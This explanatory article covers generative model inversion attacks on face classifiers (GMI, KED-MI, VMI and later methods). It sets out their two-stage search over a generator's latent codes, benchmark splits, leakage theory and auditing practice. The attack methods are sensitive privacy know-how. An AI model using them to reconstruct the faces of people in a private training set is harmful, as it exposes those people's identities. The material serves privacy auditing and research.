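# Generative model inversion attacks on neural classifiers (GMI, KED-MI, VMI) and how their success is measured

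## What a generative inversion attack does and what it needs

A face classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a probability for every person in its training set. Suppose it covers 1,000 named people, with about 30 photographs of each. For any image, it outputs 1,000 probabilities that sum to one, and its answer is the person with the highest probability. The owner may want to release the network but withhold the photographs, which is common practice. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points to public repositories where publishers post trained models without their training data. Before such a release, an auditor would want to know whether someone with the model but not the photographs can recover what a named person looks like.

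In a model inversion attack, the attacker picks one class, here one of the 1,000 people, and searches for an image that the model assigns to that class with high probability. In a generative attack, the attacker searches through the outputs of an image generator, a second network trained on public pictures of other people, so the candidates look like faces from the start. The network under attack is the target classifier, the photographs it was trained on are the private data, and an image that the attack outputs is a reconstruction. Wang and colleagues warn that a thief could use a good enough reconstruction to get past a face-recognition lock.

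Membership inference is a different privacy attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to learn whether it was in the training set. An inversion attacker starts with only a class label and produces an image, though researchers disagree about how much that image reveals about any particular training photograph.

### From a dosing model to faces

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which examined a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from medical history, demographic details and variants of two genes. The attacker had the model, the patient's actual dose and some background facts, and wanted the genotype. The attack tries each possible genotype, runs the completed record through the model, and weights the candidate by how close the predicted dose is to the real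 one and how common the record's values are in the data. It then chooses the candidate with the largest total weight. This guessed the genotype with up to 58% accuracy, against 36% without the model, and came within about five points of a regression trained on the private data to predict genotype. It also did about 4% better on patients in the training set than on others, so some of the leaked information was specific to those patients.

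An attacker can try every value of a gene with three variants, but not every combination of brightnesses in a small grey photograph with about 10,000 pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) replaced enumeration with gradient descent. The gradient gives how much a small change in each pixel's brightness would raise or lower the model's probability for the chosen person. The attack started from an image of all zeros and shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised this probability. It repeated this step up to 5,000 times, stopping early if progress stalled.

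The 2015 attack was tested on three small networks trained on 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people. Paid online workers compared a reconstruction with five photographs and either picked out the person or answered that the person was absent. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right 75% of the time, while random guessing would have scored under 20%. The two networks with hidden layers gave worse pictures, one a faint outline of a face and the other a blur. These networks were also more accurate classifiers, with error rates of 4.2% and 3.3% against 7.5% for the simplest, so it was reasonable at the time to conclude that better networks would be harder to invert.

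### Why a search over pixels fails on deep networks

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, applied the 2015 method to three much deeper face classifiers, VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, each trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers assigned the resulting images to the intended person, but the images were patterns with no recognisable face.

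The target classifier's own output therefore cannot be used to measure success. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network, the evaluation classifier, to recognise the same private people, and used it to classify the reconstructions. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigns to the intended class. For the pixel search, it was 0% on all three networks. It was still only 0% or 1% when they counted any reconstruction for which the intended person was among the evaluation classifier's five most likely classes.

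Images of this kind are adversarial examples, inputs that one network classifies confidently even though a person would recognise nothing in them. A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations look like a photograph. Training fixes the classifier's behaviour on photographs but leaves it largely unconstrained on other inputs, so it gives a great many non-photographs a high probability of being any given person. A search that can change every pixel freely will usually find one of these long before it finds a face.

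How badly the same pixel search fails varies by dataset. On handwritten digits, with a small target network and five private classes, it reached 40% attack accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing. On chest X-rays with seven disease classes, it reached 14%, no better than guessing.

### The generator and the two-stage template

The remedy is to restrict the search to realistic images, usually with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a short list of random numbers (100 in one common design), into an image. The discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. During training, the discriminator learns to score real photographs above generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores highly. If training goes well, almost any random code yields a plausible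 face, and a slight change to the code changes the face slightly. The attacker now adjusts 100 numbers instead of 12,288 pixel values.

GMI, short for generative model inversion, is the attack that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, and its two stages have been the template for the field since. In the first stage the attacker collects public data, meaning face images that include none of the private people, and trains the generator and discriminator on them. The images need no labels. In the second stage both networks stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the latent code that solves

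$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{id}}(z) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(z).$$

The first term is the identity loss. In GMI it is $L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log p_y(G(z))$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the target classifier gives to the chosen person $y$. If the first random face gets a probability of 0.001, about what an even spread over 1,000 people would give, the loss is 6.9. It falls to 0.7 at a probability of one half and to 0.01 at 99%. The second term is the prior loss, in GMI $L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -D(G(z))$, which is low when the discriminator scores the image as real. It is there because a generator can still produce poor images from unusual codes, and a search driven by the identity loss alone is liable to find them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism the attacker will give up for a higher target probability. (The GMI paper puts the weight on the identity loss instead, which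 comes to the same thing up to an overall scale.)

At each step of the search, the attacker generates an image from the current code, runs it through the target classifier and the discriminator, and computes the two losses. Backpropagation through these networks and the generator then gives the gradient of the losses with respect to the code, and the attacker uses this gradient to adjust the code. After many steps, the image $G(z^*)$ is the reconstruction.

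Nothing in the public data shows the chosen person, so any likeness in the reconstruction should come from the target classifier. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a control that produced faces from public knowledge alone. The faces were realistic, but their attack accuracy was 0%. GMI reached 28% on VGG16, 44% on ResNet-152 and 46% on face.evoLVe, and between 53% and 76% when any of the top five answers counted. The stronger classifiers leaked more, the reverse of the 2015 result. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier predicts well by tying features closely to labels, and the attack exploits those ties.

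A geometric account of why the generator helps so much comes from Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Write $J$ for the table of how each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule the gradient that reaches the code is $J^\top \nabla_x L$, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient over pixels of the identity loss. A step of size $\eta$ on the code therefore changes the image by approximately

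$$-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L.$$

Each update to the image is a combination of changes the generator can make, so any part of the pixel gradient that would push the image away from the generator's range of faces has no effect.

Most of the pixel gradient lies outside the directions the generator can follow. Peng and colleagues measured the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along those directions, so a score of 1 means all of it does. With $k$ numbers in the code and $d$ in the image, a random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.09 for a code of 100 numbers and a 64-by-64 colour image. Against an ordinary VGG16 face classifier, the scores were only slightly higher than this, and they stayed low as the classifier's confidence in the target rose. A search over pixels therefore follows a gradient that is nearly all noise to the attacker.

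They also fine-tuned a 100-person classifier to have better-aligned gradients, to test whether this made it easier to invert. Attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8% even though the classifier's own test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. When they pushed the fine-tuning further, test accuracy fell too far and attack accuracy dropped to 69.7%. A gain of three points from a single attack run per model is modest support for the causal claim. The gradient measurements seem more solid to me.

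### What GMI, KED-MI and VMI change

GMI is the simplest form of the template. It trains a generator mainly to produce realistic images, then searches for one latent code for the chosen class. KED-MI, from Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, uses the target classifier's probabilities on the public images to train the discriminator, then fits a bell-shaped distribution of codes to each class instead of a single code. VMI, from Wang and colleagues, derives the second stage from variational inference, a method for approximating a probability distribution that cannot be computed directly. It fits a distribution of codes to each class, and the attacker can trade the spread of that distribution against accuracy.

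Later attacks keep the same basic objective. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) write it as an identity loss plus a weighted prior loss and credit the framework to GMI. PPA, one of the attacks they test, uses a stronger generator and a more careful search, and reaches 86% attack accuracy on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on celebrity photographs. This result is not directly comparable with GMI's 44%, because the dataset and image resolution also differ, but it gives an idea of how vulnerable an unprotected classifier now is.

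### What the attacker is assumed to have

All three attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the target classifier's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads a published model has this access, as does an auditor working for the model's owner. The attacker also needs public data of the same general kind as the training data, and must know which of the 1,000 outputs belongs to which person in order to identify whose face has been reconstructed.

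The attacker has no access to the private photographs, even in damaged form. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a photograph of the person with the centre of the face blocked out, attack accuracy rose from 28–46% to 78–82%, so scores obtained with such a photograph are a poor guide to how well an attack works without one.

Many real attackers have less than white-box access. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interfaces that return the full list of probabilities from those that return only the winning label, and attacks exist for both. Neither kind of interface gives the attacker the model's gradient. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that estimating it by slightly changing the pixels and querying the model again would take about 20,000 queries per step for their small grey images, or 50 to 80 days for a single experiment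 on either of their two larger networks. Later black-box attacks use other methods to avoid this problem.

A white-box test does not necessarily show the worst case, even though the attacker knows all of the model's parameters. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) ranks the white-box attacker as the strongest, but adds that black-box attacks built on GANs can produce better reconstructions than their white-box equivalents. More access gives an attacker more options, but a particular white-box attack may make poor use of them. An auditor who runs GMI with full access and recovers nothing has tested only GMI, and another attack might still succeed.

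## Choosing the target classifier and the public images

An auditor testing an owner's model can choose the public images but not the target classifier. Before interpreting a low score, the auditor needs to know that the attack works. The auditor can check this by running it on a classifier like those in the published experiments. Most of these experiments use a few datasets and split them by class, with some classes becoming the private data and the others supplying the public data.

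### The standard test bed

The main dataset is CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Zhang and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people as private data, trained the target classifier on 90% of them (about 27 per person) and tested it on the rest. The public data came from the other 9,177 people. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same split, with 30,027 private photographs and 30,000 public ones. Both groups cropped each picture to its centre, which removes most of the background, and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels. The other datasets follow the same pattern.

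| Dataset | Private data | Public data | Target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1,000 people, about 30,000 photographs | Other people | VGG16, ResNet-152 or face.evoLVe |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Five of the ten digits | The other five | Small network with three convolutional layers |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer | Dogs, frogs, horses, ships, trucks | VGG16 |
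| ChestX-ray8 | 10,000 X-rays, seven classes | 10,000 X-rays, seven other classes | ResNet-18 |

Small differences in the split between private and public data can change attack accuracy substantially. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues made the digits 5 to 9 private and reported 80% attack accuracy for GMI. Chen and colleagues made 0 to 4 private, and GMI scored 8%. When they attacked the digit 0, GMI tended to generate a 6, which has a similar shape and was in the public data. The target classifier labeled the 6 as a 0 because its only classes were the digits 0 to 4. The choice of private digits may not explain the whole gap, since Zhang and colleagues also added artificial digits to their public set. They also reported higher GMI scores than Chen and colleagues on chest X-rays (71% against 21%) and on the CelebA VGG16 (28% against 21%). An auditor who wants a baseline should therefore rerun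 the attack instead of copying a score from a paper.

Newer work mostly uses larger images. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 19 attacks and defences, offers its datasets at both 64-by-64 and 224-by-224 pixels. Its private data are either the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA or all 530 actors in FaceScrub. The public data are usually FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality portraits from the photo site Flickr. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) also treats FaceScrub and CelebA as the two main high-resolution datasets, and ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 as the usual target classifiers.

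The older attacks do worse at the larger size. Against ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, Qiu and colleagues found that KED-MI fell from 40% to 25% and GMI from 15% to 7%, while PPA rose from 84% to 91%.

### Keeping the private people out of the public images

Suppose the public images included twenty photographs of Alice, who is also in the classifier's private training set. The generator could learn to produce her face from those photographs, and the attack would only have to find the right latent code. The reconstruction would look like Alice and count as a success even though the attacker already had her photographs, so the score would no longer measure what the classifier reveals about its training data.

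The measured effect of an overlap is smaller than this argument implies, at least for GMI. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, attacked a FaceScrub classifier using CelebA as public data, and found that 296 of FaceScrub's 530 people also appear in CelebA. Removing all 296 lowered GMI's attack accuracy by only about 2%, probably because their 6,878 photographs make up just 3% of CelebA and so had little effect on what the generator learned. KED-MI might benefit more from an overlap, because it uses the target classifier to label the public images, and the classifier would tend to label Alice's photographs as Alice.

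*DiffMI* (2025) gives a second measurement, for an attack on face-recognition systems that turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of choosing among fixed classes. The attacker starts from the embedding of one photograph of the victim. The experiment compared victims from CelebA-HQ, the dataset used to train the generator, with victims from LFW, a separate dataset, and scored how often a reconstruction matched the victim's other photographs. The paper calls the gains from attacking people in CelebA-HQ marginal. That is fair for three of the four systems, where the scores differed by at most three points in either direction, but on FaceNet the score was 84.7% for CelebA-HQ and 74.5% for LFW. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the overlap between the victims and the generator's training data may not be the cause.

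Overlap is easy to check when both datasets list names. FFHQ has no names, so the auditor has to compute a face embedding for every private and public photograph, find the closest pairs and inspect them by eye. This is how *DiffMI* found that 8 of its 100 LFW people were also in CelebA-HQ. Chen and colleagues state that their public and private classes never overlap, but describe no such check for their test with FaceScrub as public data and CelebA as private data. Any overlap there would probably have helped the attack, so it would not explain the low score they report.

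Splitting a single dataset by person avoids the problem. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025), which attacks image-search models, uses the images of 200 people in FaceScrub as private data and those of the other 330 as public data. It also splits the 83 people in a smaller dataset, PubFig83, into 50 private and 33 public. But the private and public images then share a source, a camera style and a cropping method, and a real attacker's public images might not match the private ones in these ways.

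Liu and colleagues argue that a real attacker who gathers enough faces will probably include some of the people in the private data without knowing it. An auditor can run a second test that allows for this overlap, but its score would measure how well such an attacker does overall rather than how much the classifier leaks.

### How the public images change the score

The number of public images seems to matter less than how closely they resemble the private ones. When Zhang and colleagues cut the public set from 1,000 people to 100, GMI's attack accuracy fell from 78% to 72% on VGG16, from 81% to 75% on LeNet (a much smaller network), and from 77% to 70% on face.evoLVe.

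Zhang and colleagues do not state the setting for these scores, but the VGG16 score and the accompanying pixel-search scores match those for an attacker who holds a photograph of the victim with the centre of the face blocked out. This attacker's generator only has to fill in the middle of a face, so the loss from a small public set could well be larger for an attacker who has no photograph of the victim.

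In the same experiment, using PubFig83 for the public images lowered the scores to between 48% and 56%. PubFig83 has more people in sunglasses than CelebA, and its faces are less neatly framed. Rotating each picture until the eyes were level and cropping away the background raised the scores to between 66% and 70%. Since PubFig83 covers only 83 people, the fairest comparison is with the 100-person CelebA set, and there the remaining loss is five points on VGG16, nine on LeNet and none on face.evoLVe. Much of the drop therefore came from poor alignment and cropping, which an attacker can correct quickly.

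Changing the public dataset lowers attack accuracy more when the attacker has no photograph of the victim. Against the CelebA VGG16, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72% for KED-MI with CelebA faces as public data, 36% with FFHQ faces and 13% with FaceScrub faces. For GMI, the corresponding figures were 21%, 15% and 3%. They suggest that FaceScrub did worst because its pictures have lower resolution, and some are badly lit or show only part of a face.

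Some later attacks tolerate a poor match much better. Qiu and colleagues attacked a high-resolution ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, using first FFHQ as public data and then MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum. With the switch to MetFaces, KED-MI fell from 17.4% to 0.2% and PPA from 93.6% to 46.3%. IF-GMI, which also searches over the generator's internal layers, fell only from 98.6% to 93.4%. The classifier was the same throughout, so KED-MI's 0.2% is almost no evidence of how private it is. Wang and colleagues require only that public data share "some structural similarity" with the private data, but how much similarity is enough depends on the attack.

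### Why a more predictive classifier is easier to invert

Zhang and colleagues back their finding that stronger classifiers leak more with a theorem. Split an image into a sensitive part $x_s$, such as the face, and a part $x_{ns}$ that the attacker already has, such as the background. If the attacker has only a label, $x_{ns}$ is empty. Let $p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns})$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to class $y$. The predictive power of the sensitive part is

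$$U_f(x_{ns}, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns}) - \log p_f(y \mid x_{ns})\big].$$

The average is over true images of the class, and $p_f(y \mid x_{ns})$ is the model's prediction without the sensitive part. Suppose a 1,000-person classifier assigns Alice a probability of 0.001 when the input contains no face. If it assigns her 0.9 on every real photograph of her, the predictive power is $\log 0.9 - \log 0.001 \approx 6.8$. A weaker model that assigns her 0.5 on the same photographs has a predictive power of 6.2.

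The best an attacker can do is combine the model with knowledge of what faces look like in general, using Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns})\; p(x_s \mid x_{ns})}{p_f(y \mid x_{ns})}.$$

The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of the prior $p(x_s \mid x_{ns})$, which in practice comes from the generator. It measures the attack by how close this distribution is to the true one, $p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Theorem 1 states that if $U_{f_1}(x_{ns}, y) \ge U_{f_2}(x_{ns}, y)$ for every class, then

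$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p_{f_1}(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})\big) \le D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p_{f_2}(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})\big).$$

Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence gives $D_{\text{KL}} = C - U_f$, where $C$ depends on the true distribution of images but not on the model. Every gain in predictive power, $U_f$, therefore reduces the divergence between the attacker's distribution and the true one by the same amount.

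The theorem applies to an ideal attacker who recovers the whole distribution. It does not guarantee that a gradient search will find a good image, and its assumption about the prior fails when the public data is badly matched.

#### The apparent conflict with overfitting

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that inversion risk grows with overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. For a given training performance, a more overfitted model predicts new data worse, so by Theorem 1 it should leak less.

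The two results measure different things. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the success rate on people in the training data minus the success rate on people from the general population. They analyse the 2014 attack on a regression model, in the simplest case where the attacker guesses a feature with two equally likely values. If changing the feature shifts the prediction by $\tau$, and the model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training data and $\sigma_D$ on new data, the advantage is

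$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the attacker's success rate on training data and the second is the success rate on new data. With $\tau = 2$ and both errors equal to 1, the attacker guesses right 84% of the time for everyone, and the advantage is zero. If the training error drops to 0.5, the attacker is right for 98% of training members and still 84% of others, an advantage of 14 points.

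Under Theorem 1, the 84% would count as leakage to the extent that it beats guessing without the model. Yeom and colleagues deliberately exclude it because they attribute it to patterns that exist in the population anyway. They also consider an alternative definition, which compares the attacker with someone who lacks the model, and note that a more accurate model then gives a higher advantage. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues. In the warfarin study, Theorem 1 roughly measures the gain over guessing without the model, while Yeom and colleagues measure the small extra gain on training patients.

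For a face classifier, the broader measure usually matters more, because a reconstruction exposes Alice's face equally whether it resembles her training photographs or any other photograph of her.

#### What the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem by changing the predictive power of their networks, which they measured as test accuracy with the whole image minus test accuracy with only the non-sensitive part. They changed it by using more training images per class, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers). To reuse one generator for all the networks, they left out a part of GMI's generator training that depends on the target classifier. Attack performance generally rose with predictive power under all three changes and across architectures.

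Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with newer attacks on ResNet-152 classifiers of varying accuracy. Most attacks followed the trend. PPA did so fairly smoothly, while GMI and KED-MI fluctuated more. In a separate experiment, they stopped training a FaceScrub classifier early, at 86.1% test accuracy. PPA scored 83% against it, compared with 91% against their fully trained ResNet-152, which had 92.2% test accuracy.

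Comparisons between architectures are much less consistent. Qiu and colleagues also attacked MaxViT, a partly transformer-based network whose 94.6% test accuracy on FaceScrub was higher than the ResNet-152's. All eight white-box attacks still did worse against it, with PPA dropping to 52%. Test accuracy is only a rough proxy for the quantity in the theorem, and these attacks may be worse at searching through a transformer. Smith and colleagues argue that a classifier's resistance to adversarial examples also predicts leakage.

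Even two classifiers with the same architecture and dataset can give very different results. PPA scored 46% against Smith and colleagues' undefended CelebA ResNet-152 (84.5% test accuracy) and 94% against Qiu and colleagues' (90.0% test accuracy). A gap that size probably reflects differences in the attack settings as well as in the classifiers.

### Attacking several classifiers at once

An owner may release more than one model trained on the same photographs, for example a large version and a small one. Chen and colleagues extended KED-MI to this case by averaging over the models. With $M$ target classifiers, where $p_y^{(m)}$ is the probability that the $m$-th gives to the chosen person, the identity loss for a code $z$ becomes

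$$L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_y^{(m)}(G(z)),$$

averaged over the codes that KED-MI samples for that person. All the classifiers also label the public images when the attacker trains the generator.

KED-MI reached 72% on VGG16 alone and 81% on each of ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe. It reached 90% to 92% against any two together and 95% against all three. GMI improved even more in relative terms, from 21–32% on single models to 67% on all three. Combining models may help because an image that exploits one network's quirks will not fool the others, so the search has to find features that all of them associate with the person. The gain does not depend on including face.evoLVe, since the pair without it scored 92%. Including it might have inflated the results because the evaluation classifier has the same design.

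Attacking several models together can help even when their training sets only partly overlap. *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion* (2021) describes five face classifiers whose training sets had ten people in common, with the rest drawn at random from a pool of 500. Attacking all five together gave noticeably better reconstructions of the shared people than attacking one. An auditor should therefore ask which other models the owner has released that were trained on some of the same people, and include those in the test.

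### What to record

For the private data, the auditor should record the number of classes, the number of images in each, how the classes were chosen and which copy of the dataset was used. The 1,000 CelebA people with the most photographs are probably easier targets than average, because more training images per class helped GMI. FaceScrub is a list of web links, many of them now dead, so copies of it differ in size. Chen and colleagues describe it as 106,863 images, but Liu and colleagues could download only 43,149.

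The record should give the target classifier's architecture, image size and test accuracy, with accuracy preferably reported for each person as well as overall. Liu and colleagues examined four examples from their own attack and found that the reconstructions were more convincing for people the classifier recognised more reliably. The auditor should also list every other model used in the attack.

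The record of the public data should include the source, the number of images and people, the cropping and alignment, and the method and result of the overlap check. It should also state whether the attacker had any picture of the victim, even a blurred or partly covered one. If the budget allows a second run, the most useful thing to change is probably the public images, with one run using a set that closely matches the private data and the other using a set that an outsider could realistically collect.

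## How GMI searches a generator for one image per class

In GMI, the target classifier has a small role in training the generator and a large one in the search for a latent code.

### Stage one: training the generator

GMI trains its two networks with the Wasserstein objective,

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))],$$

where $x$ is a public photograph and $z$ is a random code. The expression is the average score of real photographs minus the average score of generated ones. If real photographs average 5 and generated ones 2, the gap is 3. The discriminator trains to widen this gap, and the generator trains to close it.

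In the original GAN design, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. A good discriminator gives nearly every generated image a probability close to zero, so its output is almost flat around those images and its gradient gives the generator little guidance. A Wasserstein discriminator instead outputs an unbounded score, with a limit on how fast the score can change between similar images, which usually keeps the gradient useful. In the second stage, the attacker uses the gradient of the same discriminator to steer the search away from unrealistic faces.

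Realistic faces are not enough for the search to work. Suppose the generator's faces differed only in ways that the target classifier ignores, such as lighting. The classifier would then give Alice the same probability whatever the code, and the search would have nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a diversity term, which the generator tries to make as large as possible:

$$L_{\text{div}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert}\right].$$

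Here $F$ is the target classifier's feature extractor, which turns an image into the features that the last layer converts into probabilities. Two random codes of 100 numbers lie about 14 units apart. If the features of the faces generated from them lie 28 units apart, the ratio is 2. If the features nearly coincide, the ratio is close to zero. The full objective is the Wasserstein objective minus $\lambda_d L_{\text{div}}$, with $\lambda_d = 0.5$.

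The idea comes from *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2019), which compared the images themselves rather than a classifier's features. The paper aimed to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces almost the same image for every code. It explains that a training update which moves one code's image towards a favoured output can also move the images of neighbouring codes towards it. The higher the ratio of image difference to code distance, the smaller the neighbourhood that can collapse in a single update.

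Yang and colleagues also relate the ratio to the generator's gradient, and the same argument works for GMI. Write $h(z) = F(G(z))$ for the features that a code produces. Then

$$\frac{\lVert h(z_2) - h(z_1)\rVert}{\lVert z_2 - z_1\rVert} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \big\lVert \nabla_z h\big(z_1 + t(z_2 - z_1)\big)\big\rVert \, dt.$$

The right-hand side is the average sensitivity of the features to the code along the straight line between $z_1$ and $z_2$. Increasing the left-hand side therefore forces this sensitivity up. During the search, the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the code depends on this same sensitivity, so the search would barely change the code if the generator's sensitivity were very low.

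Putting too much weight on the diversity term makes the images worse. Yang and colleagues tested this on a generator that turns label maps into photographs. They measured FID, which is how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and scored how different the outputs look from one another. Without the diversity term, FID was 85 and the diversity score was 0.01. A weight of 8 improved them to 57 and 0.18. A weight of 20 raised the diversity score only to 0.20, while FID worsened to 191. These weights do not transfer to GMI, because distances between features have a different scale for each target classifier. An auditor should look at a sample of generated faces before starting the search, since a generator that produces unrealistic faces will make any classifier seem hard to invert.

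The diversity term also makes the attack require more computation, because the attacker must train a separate generator for each target classifier. Zhang and colleagues left the term out of their predictive-power tests and do not report how much attack accuracy it adds.

### Stage two: searching for the code

With both networks fixed, the attacker solves

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda_i \log p_y(G(z)).$$

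The first term is the prior loss and the second is the identity loss, now multiplied by the weight $\lambda_i$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to 100, which makes the weighted identity loss about 690 at a target probability of 0.001, 69 at one half and 1 at 99%. Early in the search, the updates therefore mainly push the image toward a face that the classifier labels as the chosen person. The discriminator has more influence once the target probability is high. Because a Wasserstein score has no fixed scale, 100 may be too high or too low for a different discriminator.

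Each search starts from a random code and takes 1,500 steps of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.02 and momentum of 0.9. The momentum term adds 90% of the previous step to each new one, which helps the search keep moving across flat stretches and small bumps.

The attacker repeats the search from five random codes because the result of gradient descent depends on where it starts. One start might lead to a face with the wrong sex or age, where no small change to the code lowers the loss, while another reaches a lower loss. The attacker keeps the result with the lowest identity loss, which is the one to which the target classifier assigns the highest probability for the class.

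This selection rule uses only what the attacker has. The evaluation classifier would rank the five faces more reliably, but training it requires the private photographs. The rule is weak because it relies on the target classifier's confidence, which was high even for the meaningless patterns that the pixel search produced. It also ignores the discriminator's score, so it can select a less realistic face. Chen and colleagues measured lower scores for GMI, which may be partly because they averaged over the five results instead of selecting one.

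### When the attacker has a damaged photograph

People often blur or cover faces in published photographs to protect anonymity. GMI has a variant for an attacker who has such a photograph of the victim and wants to restore the face.

The generator in this variant processes the latent code in one branch and the damaged photograph in another, then combines them into a complete face through a shared set of layers. If part of the photograph is covered, the generator also receives a map of the missing pixels. The code still controls how the generator fills in the face, so in the second stage the attacker searches for the code as before, keeping the photograph fixed.

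For a covered photograph, GMI trains two discriminators. The global discriminator scores the whole image, which penalises a face that does not fit the head or the lighting. The local discriminator scores a randomly chosen patch that includes part of the mask's edge, which penalises visible seams. An earlier method for inpainting (filling in missing parts of pictures) merged the outputs of two such discriminators into one score. Zhang and colleagues kept the scores separate because training then converged faster. A blurred photograph has no mask edge, so GMI uses only the global discriminator for it.

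Zhang and colleagues tested two masks. The centre mask covers the eyes and nose but can leave the mouth visible. The "face T" mask covers all the features they thought revealed a person's identity.

### Results on CelebA

GMI was compared with two baselines. The first is the 2015 pixel search, which starts from the damaged photograph when the attacker has one. The second is inpainting, which uses a generator trained on public data to produce a realistic face that fits whatever photograph the attacker has, without using the target classifier. The table gives attack accuracy for each setting, with a range where the pixel search's accuracy differed between networks.

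| Attacker's photograph | Pixel search | Inpainting baseline | GMI, VGG16 | GMI, ResNet-152 | GMI, face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 28% | 44% | 46% |
| Blurred | 0–1% | 6% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Face T mask | 11% | 20% | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Centre mask | 9–14% | 34% | 78% | 80% | 82% |

A damaged photograph helps the attack most against VGG16, the weakest network. Without a photograph, the attack scores 18 points lower on VGG16 than on face.evoLVe, but with a centre-masked photograph the difference is only four points. Tests with masked photographs are therefore a poor way to compare how much different classifiers leak.

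The reconstructions also revealed general attributes. When the attacks were given no photograph, a separate attribute classifier found the correct sex in 74% of GMI's reconstructions, compared with 51% for the inpainting baseline and 47% for the pixel search. For blond hair, the figures were 78%, 64% and 55%. An auditor who counts only correct identifications could miss this leakage.

### Why the inpainting baseline matters

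Suppose an auditor runs GMI with centre-masked photographs and reports 82%. The inpainting baseline reaches 34% from the same photographs without using the target classifier, so the classifier doesn't account for the whole 82%. The visible mouth, hair and outline narrow down who the person is, and a generator trained on many faces can plausibly fill in the rest.

The baseline still scores 20% with the face T mask, even though that mask is supposed to hide everything identifying. The evaluation classifier may be using hair, clothing or background, especially if it saw the unmasked version of the same photograph during training.

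Subtracting the baseline gives a rough estimate of how much the target classifier adds. For face.evoLVe, the difference is 46 points with no photograph, 45 with a blurred one, 44 with the face T mask and 48 with the centre mask. For ResNet-152, it stays between 43 and 46. So when the photograph raises the face.evoLVe result from 46% to 82%, it raises the baseline by nearly as much. For VGG16, however, the difference grows from 28 points with no photograph to 44 with the centre mask. Perhaps its gradients are too weak to find the right face without a photograph, but good enough to choose between faces that already fit one.

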